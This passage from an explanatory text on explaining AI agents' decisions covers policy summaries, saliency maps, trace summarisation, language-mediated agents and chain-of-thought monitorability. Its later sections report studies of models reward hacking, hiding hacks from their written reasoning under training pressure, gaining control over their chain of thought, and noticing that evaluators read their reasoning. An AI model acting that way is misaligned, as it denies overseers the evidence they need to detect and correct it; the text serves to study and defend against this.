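Suppose the 50 recorded trips include one at three o'clock on a quiet public holiday, when the robot took the service corridor although the main one was empty. That trip is the best evidence that the robot chooses its route by the time of day. The episode summary would probably mention it, but the policy summary could easily omit it, since one trip in 50 hardly affects what the robot "usually" does.

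A language model also writes a different summary each time, so SySLLM generates several candidates and picks one. It converts each candidate Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ) that represents its meaning, and averages the K lists:

c = (1/K) Σ φ(Tᵢ), dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖.

The distance dᵢ is how far a candidate is from the average. Admoni and colleagues found that candidates near the average tended to be general and those further away more specific, so they chose one from the middle. In the grid worlds, K was 10 and the system chose the fifth closest candidate.

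The paper calls the result a consensus, but the method selects one whole candidate rather than merging the ten. The result can therefore include a claim that appears in none of the other nine candidates and omit one that all nine share. Checking each claim against all ten candidates, or better still against the captions, would come closer to a consensus.

To assess the summaries, six experts, all graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own. The researchers split all the summaries into individual points and counted a full match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. On average, SySLLM covered 84 per cent of the experts' points, and the experts' judgements supported 84 per cent of the points in its summaries. Every expert rejected its claim that an agent crossing a maze "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

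The experts judged visible behaviour, so these scores don't show whether a summary gives the agent's reasons. The language model had only observations, actions and rewards, so it had to infer any reasons it gave. Readers may not notice this. One participant in a later comparison wrote that an agent seemed to turn at random corners and that the summary explained why. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) concludes that the more abstract and fluent an explanation becomes, the harder it is to assess whether it reflects what the agent does.

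### Pictures and clips

Some details that a summary leaves out are easier to show than to describe. A saliency map is a heat map laid over an agent's visual input. A common way to make one is to blur a small region of the image, run the network again and record how much its output changes. Regions where blurring changes the output a lot appear bright. On the camera robot's view of the main corridor, the people should appear bright.

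Researchers have used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour, usually without testing the explanations. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

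The researchers tested three explanations by changing the state of a game and checking how the saliency map responded. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and observers have concluded that the agent aims for the tunnel because saliency maps are bright around it. If the agent does aim for it, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the patch faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended at least partly on where things were on the screen.

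In the maze game Amidar, the on-screen score was bright on the saliency maps for most of the game, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same, so they couldn't show which changes mattered to the agent. The third explanation was that the agent watches nearby enemies more closely, because they looked brighter on the maps. When the researchers measured this, they found no substantial link between an enemy's distance from the agent and its brightness.

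The paper concludes that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but don't explain it. A researcher should state which objects are bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should result, and then test this by changing the objects. For example, a bright patch at the end of the hospital corridor could cover both a group of people and the window behind them. The map will look much the same whether the robot is responding to the crowd or judging the time from the daylight. The engineers can find out which by sending it towards a similar crowd after dark.

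A map shows only one moment, but a program can show behaviour over time by selecting video clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the method that Admoni and colleagues compared with SySLLM, picks moments that it rates as important and that differ from each other. In their study it chose 20 from 300 recorded episodes. A clip accurately shows what the agent did, including timing and movement that a sentence would lose. But viewers have to work out why the agent did it, and the selection may omit the case they care about. Most participants preferred the written summaries, though they were about equally good at recognising an agent from either form.

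The different forms suit different questions:

| Question | Suitable form | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where will the robot go next? | Route on a floor plan | Why it chose that route |
| Why this route and not that one? | Sentence based on the decomposed scores | Which inputs produced the scores |
| What in the image might have affected this choice? | Saliency map | Which object in a bright region mattered, and how |
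| What does the robot do when it meets a crowd? | Video clips | Whether the clips are typical |
| How does it behave in general? | Written policy summary | Exceptions, and whether the stated reasons are true |

Combining forms can fill some of the gaps. A clip of the robot's odd turn outside the pharmacy, shown with the sentence about collision risk, would let the nurse see the movement and read the reason for it. She could also check one against the other. If the sentence mentions a crowd but the clip shows an empty corridor, she can tell that something is wrong.

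### Explanations in dialogue

Few users know which of these tools would answer their question. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses one for them, using language models in five roles. A coordinator reads the question and selects a tool, and an explainer puts the tool's output into words. Some questions need new program code. For these, a coder writes the code, an evaluator checks it against the user's request, and a debugger helps to repair it.

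The tools do the calculations. One estimates how much each input contributed to an action. Another splits the agent's expected reward by type and time, as in reward decomposition, but uses a simulation so the agent doesn't need retraining. The rest simulate what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. The user gets a plot and a short written interpretation of it.

TalkToAgent accepts vaguer alternatives than the methods that swap one action for another. A user can ask why the agent wasn't more cautious, and the coordinator translates "cautious" into a smoothing factor α. The simulation then replaces the agent's actions aₜ with

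a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α (aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁).

With α below 1, the new actions move only part of the way towards the agent's at each step. If the agent raised a pump from 2 volts to 4 and held it there, the cautious version with α = 0.3 would raise it to 2.6, then to 3.02, and so on. For "aggressive" behaviour, α is above 1. A user can also propose a completely different strategy, such as a simple on-off controller, which the coder writes and the simulation runs.

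The test case was a simulated system of four connected water tanks, in which an agent sets two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels. At one point, the water level in the first tank initially moves away from its target, which looks like a mistake. When a user asked about doing the opposite, the simulation showed that the first tank would improve at once, but the second tank and overall control would get worse. This comparison answers the contrastive question by showing the harm the alternative would do, much as Liu and colleagues did by forcing an agent to take a different action.

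On 90 sample questions, the language model GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of tool 96.6 per cent of the time, or 97.5 per cent when its instructions included a few examples. The smallest model tested scored 85.0 per cent without examples. Most errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could handle.

Choosing the right tool doesn't guarantee that the text about its output is correct. Kim and colleagues checked the text only by examining examples from this one system. They also told the explainer to relate each result to how the tanks work, which makes the answer more useful but lets the model add correct physics that played no part in the agent's decision. The coordinator must return an error if no tool fits the question, which is a good safeguard. The system explains only particular moments, so the safety officer couldn't use it to learn how an agent behaves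 in general.

TalkToAgent uses language models to explain a different agent. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should help people understand the model itself. Over several turns of conversation, the model would work out what the user knows and has misunderstood, and use this to decide what to explain next, sometimes without being asked. The user would in turn come to understand the model better. Kim and colleagues compare the model to a teacher whose success depends on what the student learns.

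Sreedharan and colleagues' planning agents also estimated what the user knew using an explicit lattice of models. In agentic interpretability, the estimate could be whatever the language model retains from the conversation, such as that the user has never heard of gravitational waves. This needs far less preparation, but an engineer can't inspect the estimate or prove that an explanation resolves the user's question.

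The paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples, and Kim, Hewitt and colleagues are frank about its weaknesses:

- A conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive. For safety-critical uses they think methods that inspect the model's internal workings may be a better fit.
- The method is hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of it. Two users with similar training can have very different conversations.
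- The model's picture of the user may affect its behaviour in subtle, unwanted ways.
- A conversation doesn't leave a single result that others can examine, as a saliency map does. They suggest that the model should write a report at the end.

They also suggest combining conversation with inspection. Researchers could alter a model's activations while asking it what changed, then compare its answers with the observed effects. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it didn't control. Without such a check, a patient and well-adapted conversation could make a false account more convincing.

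### Summarising the traces of language-model agents

For a language-model agent, much of the record is already in words. Its trace contains the instructions it received, the text it wrote, the tools it used and the results they returned. But the trace of a long task can be about as long as a novel, which makes it difficult to use. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that such a trace can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and that most of it is irrelevant to any particular failure.

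Reading traces by hand is slow. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers took 8 to 12 minutes for each record of agents working on industrial tasks, so reading the 224 records in the paper's main comparison once would take between 30 and 45 hours. A language model also checked the same records for invented content, but when a tool had failed and the agent correctly reported the error, the model sometimes labelled the report as a fabrication. If a travel agent truthfully reported that the payment page was down, an overview based on such labels would wrongly describe the report as made up.

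Very long traces cause another kind of error because they can exceed the amount of text a language model accepts or, even when they fit, interfere with the analysis. The result may be meaningless or invented, according to *TraceSIR* (2026). TraceSIR divides the work among several language-model agents, the last of which writes a report on the main errors across a set of tasks. Expert reviewers rated the quality of these reports 9.7 per cent higher on average than that of the alternatives.

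Other tools try to prevent invention through their instructions. *GenMem* (2026), a system that stores summaries of past runs for reuse, instructs its summarising model not to invent tools, sources, calculations or evidence. The summary must list the steps in order and record the evidence visible in the trace. If the trace contains only a final answer, the model must mark it as "low-evidence" and not make up a procedure. Instructions can't guarantee compliance, but this label gives the model an alternative to inventing the missing steps.

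The same instructions call for the steps that "most affected the final answer", which the model can't identify from the text alone. The text shows that the travel agent compared three hotels before booking one, but not whether it would have booked the same one without comparing them. To find out, someone would have to rerun the task without the comparison, as Johnson's Debrief did with features of a situation.

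Summaries are easier to check when each claim refers to its evidence. *Insights Generator* (2026) looks for patterns across many traces, and its instructions require at least 8 to 10 pieces of evidence for each finding. Each piece must include a trace identifier, an exact quotation from that trace and a short explanation of how it supports the pattern. The tool must also report how common the pattern is, and its confidence is high only if the finding rests on more than 100 traces. A reader can then check the quotations against the traces. The quotations show that something happened, but not that it caused the outcome.

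People can also check the steps directly. Commercial platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse record and display traces, but they weren't designed for systematic annotation by people. *Annotrace* (2026) adds this by having a language model propose a set of questions about the steps, which the model and a human annotator then both answer. A developer can use their disagreements to decide which steps to reread.

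All these tools need the whole trace, which users of commercial models often can't see. Some providers display only a summary of the reasoning, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that for Claude models these summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning. In one case, the model had worked through a mathematics problem, but the summary covered only how to format the answer.

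## Building agents that reason in written language

Summaries of traces, like most of the methods above, describe a decision after the agent has made it. Developers can also build an agent that writes text before it acts and chooses its action partly based on that text, so readers can see part of how it decides. A hierarchical agent's subgoals already work this way, but they are labels rather than sentences.

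### A sentence between the situation and the action

Suppose the developers split the hospital robot's network in two. A writer network takes in the camera image and produces a sentence, such as "take the service corridor". A driver network reads the sentence and steers. If s is the situation, w the sentence and a the action, the robot's policy is

P(a | s) = Σ P(w | s) P(a | w, s),

where the sum runs over every sentence the writer could produce. Statisticians call w a hidden or latent variable, because it sits between what goes in and what comes out.

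The driver needs its own view of the corridor to steer round trolleys, so s appears in the last term as well. But the driver could then learn to pick the corridor from that view and ignore the sentence. In that case, P(a | w, s) is the same for every w, and the sentence has no effect on the action. The developers could prevent this by limiting the driver's view to the two metres ahead, so that it has to get the route from the sentence.

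Even then, the design ensures only that the action depends on the sentence. At three o'clock on a quiet public holiday, the clock robot's writer might produce "The main corridor is crowded, so take the service corridor." The driver would follow the instruction, so the route would depend on the text. But the stated reason would be false, because the writer was responding to the hour. An engineer who reads the sentence can tell where the robot will go, but still has to check why the writer chose that route.

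Andreas, Klein and Levine (2018), in *Learning with Latent Language*, used a sentence as the hidden variable to help agents learn new tasks from little experience. In one experiment, an agent looks for buried treasure on a series of maps. Within a task, the treasure always lies at the same position relative to some landmark, but the agent starts without knowing the landmark or the position. The method works like this:

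1. The developers supply descriptions of many training tasks. One network learns to act on a map when given a description, and another learns to propose plausible descriptions.
2. For a new task that has no description, the agent generates many candidates.
3. It acts on each candidate for a while and records the reward.
4. It keeps the description that earned the most, then trains the acting network further with that description in place.

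The winning description is also an account of what the agent has learned, such as where to dig relative to a heart-shaped landmark. It covers the whole task, so it doesn't explain individual moves. The search selects a description by how well the acting network performs with it, so it could choose one that a person would call wrong. Further training in the last step can also change what the words mean to the network.

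In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Yarats and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to write instructions and follow them while playing a strategy game. They first recruited pairs of people to play the game together, with one person typing instructions and the other controlling the units. This produced about 76,000 instructions, each paired with the actions a person took to carry it out. An "instructor" network then learned to use the state of the game to either write a new instruction or keep the previous one. An "executor" network learned to choose the units' actions based on the instruction and the state of the game.

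This agent beat one that learned to imitate the players' actions without any language. The researchers credit the way familiar parts of language can be recombined, so that an executor that has seen "build an archer" and "attack with the cavalry" is partly prepared for "attack with the archer". Spectators can read each order before the units move, but the orders rarely include a reason for, say, building archers.

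Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune (2023) addressed this in *Thought Cloning* by training an agent on thoughts as well as actions. An upper network writes a thought from the mission, the observations so far and its earlier thoughts. A lower network then picks an action from the mission, the observations and the current thought. For each step t of a demonstration, training reduces the sum

−α log P(thoughtₜ | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log P(actionₜ | mission, observations, thoughtₜ).

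The sum is small when the agent gives a high probability to both the demonstrated thought and the demonstrated action, and α sets how much the thoughts count.

Hu and Clune tested the method in a grid world of rooms, keys and locked doors, where each mission is given as an English sentence. The agent learned faster than one that imitated only actions, and it did better on unfamiliar missions. An agent with the same two networks but no training on thoughts did much worse, so the network's extra size doesn't explain the gain. Because each thought comes before the action, a program could also stop the agent when it announced something forbidden, such as picking up a ball. This almost eliminated forbidden actions.

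Hu and Clune generated the thoughts in these demonstrations from the internal plan of a program that solves the puzzles, so every thought matched the plan that produced the action. Recordings of people thinking aloud would be less reliable because, as Ehsan and colleagues argued, people often make up plausible reasons for what they have done.

### Reasons from a graph of facts

HEX-RL (Hierarchically Explainable Reinforcement Learning) represents the situation in words and points to the facts that weighed most in each choice. Peng, Xing and colleagues, in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2022), built it for text adventure games such as Zork, in which the game describes a place and the player types commands. At each step, the agent does the following:

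1. It applies a set of questions to the game's latest text, such as "What am I carrying?", and a language model trained on such questions extracts the answers.
2. It adds the answers to a knowledge graph, a network of facts in the form ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩. It also sorts the latest facts into four smaller graphs, for the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other information such as location.
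3. An attention mechanism, which is a part of the network that learns how heavily to weight each input, assigns weights to the facts. The agent then chooses a command.
4. A program takes the facts with the largest weights and puts them into template sentences.

At one point in Zork, the agent stands on a forest path and chooses "go up". Its reasons are that it is on the forest path and that trees are interactable. Both are true, but a player can't learn from them that the tree holds a jewelled egg, which earns the agent five points when it takes the egg on the next move. The benefit of other actions comes much later. The agent earns no points for picking up a lamp, which becomes useful only when the agent has to cross a dark place.

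HEX-RL therefore produces a second, longer account after the game. It searches logs of hundreds of games played by the trained agent for later steps that depended on each action. For an action A and another step B, it estimates P(A | B), the probability that a game includes A given that it includes B. In every logged game where the agent opens the egg, it also takes the egg, so P(take egg | open egg) = 1 and opening the egg becomes a candidate reason for taking it. HEX-RL works backwards from the end of the game to build a chain of such steps.

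Two more filters shorten the chain. The first, a language model trained on transcripts of people playing text games, keeps the steps that a human player would probably take. The second keeps steps that share an object or a place with the action, earn points, or lead to a state that the agent rates as very good or very bad. The explanation left for "go up" is that the agent needs this action to take the egg.

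Explaining its reasoning did little to hurt the agent's play. Across nine games, the better of its two versions earned an average of 28.2 per cent of the available points, compared with 22.6 to 30.8 per cent for four other agents. Readers preferred explanations drawn from the graph to phrases picked out of the game's text. They also found that the longer explanation made it easier to see how the agent's moves served its goal.

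Those preferences leave open whether the reasons are faithful, and the design gives some cause for doubt. The agent's final representation of the situation is

v = q + Σ αᵢ gᵢ,

where g₁ to g₄ represent the four smaller graphs and α₁ to α₄ are their attention weights. The explanation uses only the weights. But q, which summarises the full graph and the game's text, also feeds into the decision, so a fact could influence the command through q without ever appearing in an explanation. Engineers could check by deleting a heavily weighted fact and rerunning the choice, as Debrief did.

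The longer account has the same limit as Madumal and colleagues' causal chains. It is based on what usually happens across many games, so it can show what climbing the tree is good for, but not that the agent climbed it for that purpose. Peng and colleagues found that the longer account tends to fail in games where many paths lead to the same end. In such games, few later steps depend on any one action.

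### Chain of thought in current agents

These agents could write only about treasure maps, archers, doors or eggs, and their developers had to supply sentences or questions for each task. A large language model can write about almost anything, so its chain of thought can serve as the hidden variable for nearly any task.

Researchers first obtained chains of thought by prompting ordinary models to think out loud. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output. Current reasoning models get extra reinforcement learning, in which developers usually grade only the final answer. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results with this approach to mid-2023. This training changes the reasoning only in ways that help produce rewarded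 answers, so the reasoning can include things that developers penalise in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

An agent's written reasoning also acts as a memory. A travel-booking agent built on a language model writes reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and writes more. Its earlier text usually stays in its input, so it can still use a constraint it wrote at the start ("the traveller can't arrive after six") to rule out a flight fifty steps later.

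Robots can work the same way. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the model controlling a robot arm to write out a plan, the current subtask, the direction of the next movement, and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects in the camera image before producing a motor command. This raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on difficult tasks that differed from its training, without additional robot data. People could also correct the robot's behaviour in ordinary language.

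The positions make the text easier to check. If the hospital robot had to mark each person it was avoiding, the clock robot would have to mark people in an empty corridor to write its usual sentence on a public holiday. An engineer could see the error immediately. Writing takes time, however, and a robot approaching a trolley has less time to respond than a program booking a hotel.

### When the text carries the reasoning

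Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model that writes out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise and one that does so only because training has made it tend to. The written reasoning is much better evidence of how the model reached its decision in the first case.

Language models need to write out long chains of reasoning because of the structure of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. To produce a word, a transformer passes numbers up through a fixed number of layers, L. Information can move up through the layers and across from earlier words, but it can't go back down. So a chain of steps that each depend on the one before can be only about L steps long, however long the input is. To continue the chain, the model has to write a word and read it back in at the bottom layer. If it writes n words, the longest possible chain grows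 to about n × L steps. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 words could in principle carry out 80,000 dependent steps instead of 80.

From this, Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. They call this the externalised reasoning property. The first claim follows from the architecture, while the second is an observation about current models, which learn from human writing to use words much as people do. A model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings, or write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations.

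Suppose a language model plans the hospital robot's trips. Choosing between two corridors is easy enough that the model could do it without writing anything. Planning a round of six wards, each with its own deadline, is harder, because there are 720 possible orders. If the model plans well when it writes out its reasoning and badly when it doesn't, the writing is probably helping it plan.

An engineer can also check the reasoning by changing its text. Suppose it includes "Ward 4 needs its insulin by 3.30, so it comes first." The engineer changes the time to 5.30, deletes everything after that sentence and lets the model continue. If Ward 4 moves down the list, the sentence affected the plan. If Ward 4 stays first, the model may have ignored the sentence, or it may have taken 3.30 from its instructions, so the engineer should change the time there too.

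The two checks can give different answers:

| | Changing the text changes the action | Changing the text makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **The task needs written working** | The text carries at least part of the reasoning | The model is relying on other sentences, or using the words in an unusual way |
| **The model can do the task without it** | The text can steer the model, but the model may have settled on the action before writing | The text only accompanies the decision |

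The choice of corridor probably belongs in the lower left. The model would follow an edited instruction to take the main corridor. Without the edit, it might have chosen a route before writing anything, then written a reason to match. *State over Tokens* warned about this case. An explanation the model writes after acting is weaker still, since it can't have caused the action. Researchers have turned checks like these into metrics, but the metrics have their own problems.

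A model's written reasoning can be useful even when the model writes it only out of habit. According to Korbak and colleagues, models that exploit flaws in their reward or manipulate data often write something like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at actions and outputs. But on an easy task, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, because the model didn't have to write its reasoning down.

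### What weakens the channel

Developers can lose this source of evidence if the model becomes able to do more without writing, or if its writing becomes less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) measured the first by how well a model performs with no chain of thought, and the second by how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a system is doing from the evidence it leaves. The study found four factors that affect them.

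The most important may be pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text. Developers measure success at this stage by perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where x₁ to x_N are the words of a test text. (In practice they are tokens.) A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link and calls on all the leading developers to publish their own figures. One likely reason for it is that human authors skip steps. To predict the line after "it follows that", a model has to work out some of the missing steps internally.

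This influence is hard to avoid because developers want pretraining to lower perplexity. A developer can decline to grade written reasoning, but is unlikely to choose a worse base model so that its successor has to write more.

Some architectural changes have the same effect. If a model passes its activations through the same L layers R times before it writes a word, the longest chain of steps it can take without writing anything grows from about L to about R × L. More radical designs do most of their reasoning in activations and might not need to put any of it into words. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues listed such designs among the main threats to readable reasoning.

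OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Researchers measure this control by asking a model to follow an instruction about its reasoning, such as leaving out a certain word. Low scores are reassuring because a model with little control is unlikely to be able to keep something out of its reasoning on purpose.

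Earlier evidence was more encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and longer reasoning. The November finding was that reinforcement learning can instead increase control. The two results could both be true, since they may hold for different models and kinds of training, but developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will keep control low.

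The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has tracked both measures. Its report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The institute's clearest figure is for mathematics problems that models solve without written working, with each problem rated by how long a strong student in mathematics competitions would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and they would be too high if a model had seen some of the problems in training.

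A rise from 6 minutes to 40 means that a task must be harder before a model needs to write out its reasoning. Working out the order of six wards would probably have been hard enough for the earlier models, but may not be for the newer one. Long jobs still need text, because no model can hold a day's work in a single pass through its layers. But a long job consists of many smaller decisions, and the newer model can make more of these without writing out its reasoning. A travel-booking agent's trace might show every search and booking but leave out the comparison that decided between two hotels.

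AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, but they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

### What happens when training grades the reasoning

Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable by training on it directly. Suppose a company penalises its model for writing "Let's hack" in its reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by hacking less or by hacking just as often without writing about it.

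A training run at Google showed the second response. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a small run in which the grader could see the written reasoning, so that training put direct pressure on it. The run wasn't part of any released model. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

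| Change over the training run | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61 per cent |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26 per cent |
| Share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning | Up from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent |

If hacks rose in line with the features associated with them, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The model failed to mention about 46 of them, up from about 11, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

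Google also did a similar run for comparison, in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader, and the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although it comes from one small run and the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

OpenAI investigated its accidental grading of some models' chains of thought and reached a milder conclusion, that the grading was unlikely to have made those models substantially harder to monitor. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The effect may depend on how often the grader responded to something in the reasoning and how much that counted towards the reward.

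Hiding the reasoning from the grader is sensible, but it doesn't fully protect the reasoning from the effects of training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two ways training on outputs alone can still affect the reasoning, and proposes a remedy for each. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because the answer depends partly on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

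### Whether readable reasoning can last

The case for preserving readable reasoning is that developers have few other ways to oversee agents. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, argue that methods for reading a model's internal workings need further breakthroughs before they can reliably be used for this. Written reasoning is available now, and anyone who can read can use it. It also helps developers judge their own tests. According to 凤凰网科技, Gemini 4 Argon once wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Developers who see that know to interpret the model's good behaviour in the test cautiously.

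Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If readability declines during training, a company could go back to an earlier version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

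Developers may even be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

Here C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the hospital robot is equally likely to take either corridor, H(Y) is one bit. A chain of thought that settles the route has one bit of mutual information with the output, while vague remarks about safety have close to none.

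The reward needs no human labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to shorten its reasoning and one trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. Text can be informative without containing the reasons, though. "I will take the service corridor" is enough to predict the route, and it would be just as informative from the clock robot as from the camera robot. But the researchers also found that the chain of thought became more relevant to the final answer, which an announcement alone wouldn't explain.

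The opposing case is that readable reasoning is a by-product of models' current limitations. OpenAI, which relies on chains of thought in its own safety cases, concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as it builds more intelligent systems. AISI sees no sign that the trends it measured will reverse on their own. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both reported that their newest models are harder to monitor. A company that gave up better pretraining or a deeper architecture to keep its model's reasoning readable would also risk falling behind competitors that didn't.

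Some forms of process supervision, in which developers grade the steps of a model's reasoning, might make models safer but their written reasoning less revealing. Korbak and colleagues think this is plausible but far from clear, and warn that an unconditional commitment to preserving today's readable chains of thought could rule out such methods. They also decline to recommend showing users the full reasoning. This would let more people spot problems, but it could push companies to train the reasoning to look respectable.

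The decline may come from capability itself or from choices that developers can change. The link with perplexity suggests that capability is the cause. The Google run suggests that developers' choices are, as does a comparison by Cheng, who notes that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had more control over its chain of thought in October 2026 than any current model. If control simply rose with capability, the newest models should have the most. Most likely, careful training can keep the text honest for longer on tasks that need written reasoning, while the share of such tasks keeps shrinking.

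Builders of narrow agents have more control over this than builders of general ones. The hospital robot's developers can limit what the driver network sees, so that it can get the route only from the writer network's sentence, however capable the writer network becomes. To learn why the writer network produced that sentence, they would still have to examine its activations.

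## Translating an agent's internal activity into words

The writer network's activations are unlabelled, so the engineers can't tell why it produced its sentence just by looking at them. They could train a probe for something they already suspect, such as the hour, but it would detect only that. With a tool that turned activations into sentences, they wouldn't need to start with a guess. The tool would also help when an agent writes nothing about a decision, or writes something they have reason to doubt. But nobody has correct translations to train such a tool on or to check it against.

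### Meaning as what a listener comes to believe

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) faced this difficulty in *Translating Neuralese*, with agents that had learned to send each other messages. The messages are lists of numbers whose use the agents settle on during training, so no dictionary links them to English. In one task, two cars that cannot see each other coordinate their way through an intersection by exchanging these messages.

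The researchers' solution was to compare effects on a listener. A message and a phrase mean the same thing if they lead the listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Let x be the sender's situation, y the listener's, z the message and w a phrase. The mismatch between z and w is

D(z, w) = E[Σ P(x | z, y) log (P(x | z, y) / P(x | w, y))],

where the sum runs over the sender's possible situations and E averages over the listener's. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The translation of z is the phrase with the smallest mismatch. To estimate the beliefs, the researchers used records of when the agents sent each message and when people doing the same task used each phrase.

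Suppose a robot in a hospital's main corridor sends another robot at the pharmacy a message that implies a 90 per cent chance that the corridor is crowded. When porters radio "it's packed here", the corridor is crowded 95 per cent of the time, and when they radio "I'm running late", it is crowded 70 per cent of the time. The mismatch for the first phrase is 0.9 log(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.05), or about 0.02. For the second it is about 0.12, so the translation is "it's packed here". A method that chose the phrase porters use most often in a crowd might pick "on my way", but they use that phrase everywhere, so the listener would learn nothing from it about whether the corridor is crowded.

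Andreas and colleagues proved that players who talk through a translator of this kind lose little reward, provided the beliefs match closely. But the method needs messages with a listener, and most activations are used only by the network's own later layers. There is also no record of people using phrases in the same position. Later researchers trained a language model to read the activations.

### Questions with known answers

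One way to train a model to describe another model's activations in words is to ask it only questions whose answers the researchers already know. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) used conversations in which a model had been told to adopt a particular manner, such as talking like a pirate. They trained a second model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the first model's activations.

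In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. They also added a task that needs no human labels, in which the reader predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. They call the resulting reader an activation oracle.

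The oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with some extra training. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. At each placeholder, software adds the target model's activation v to the oracle's own early activation h:

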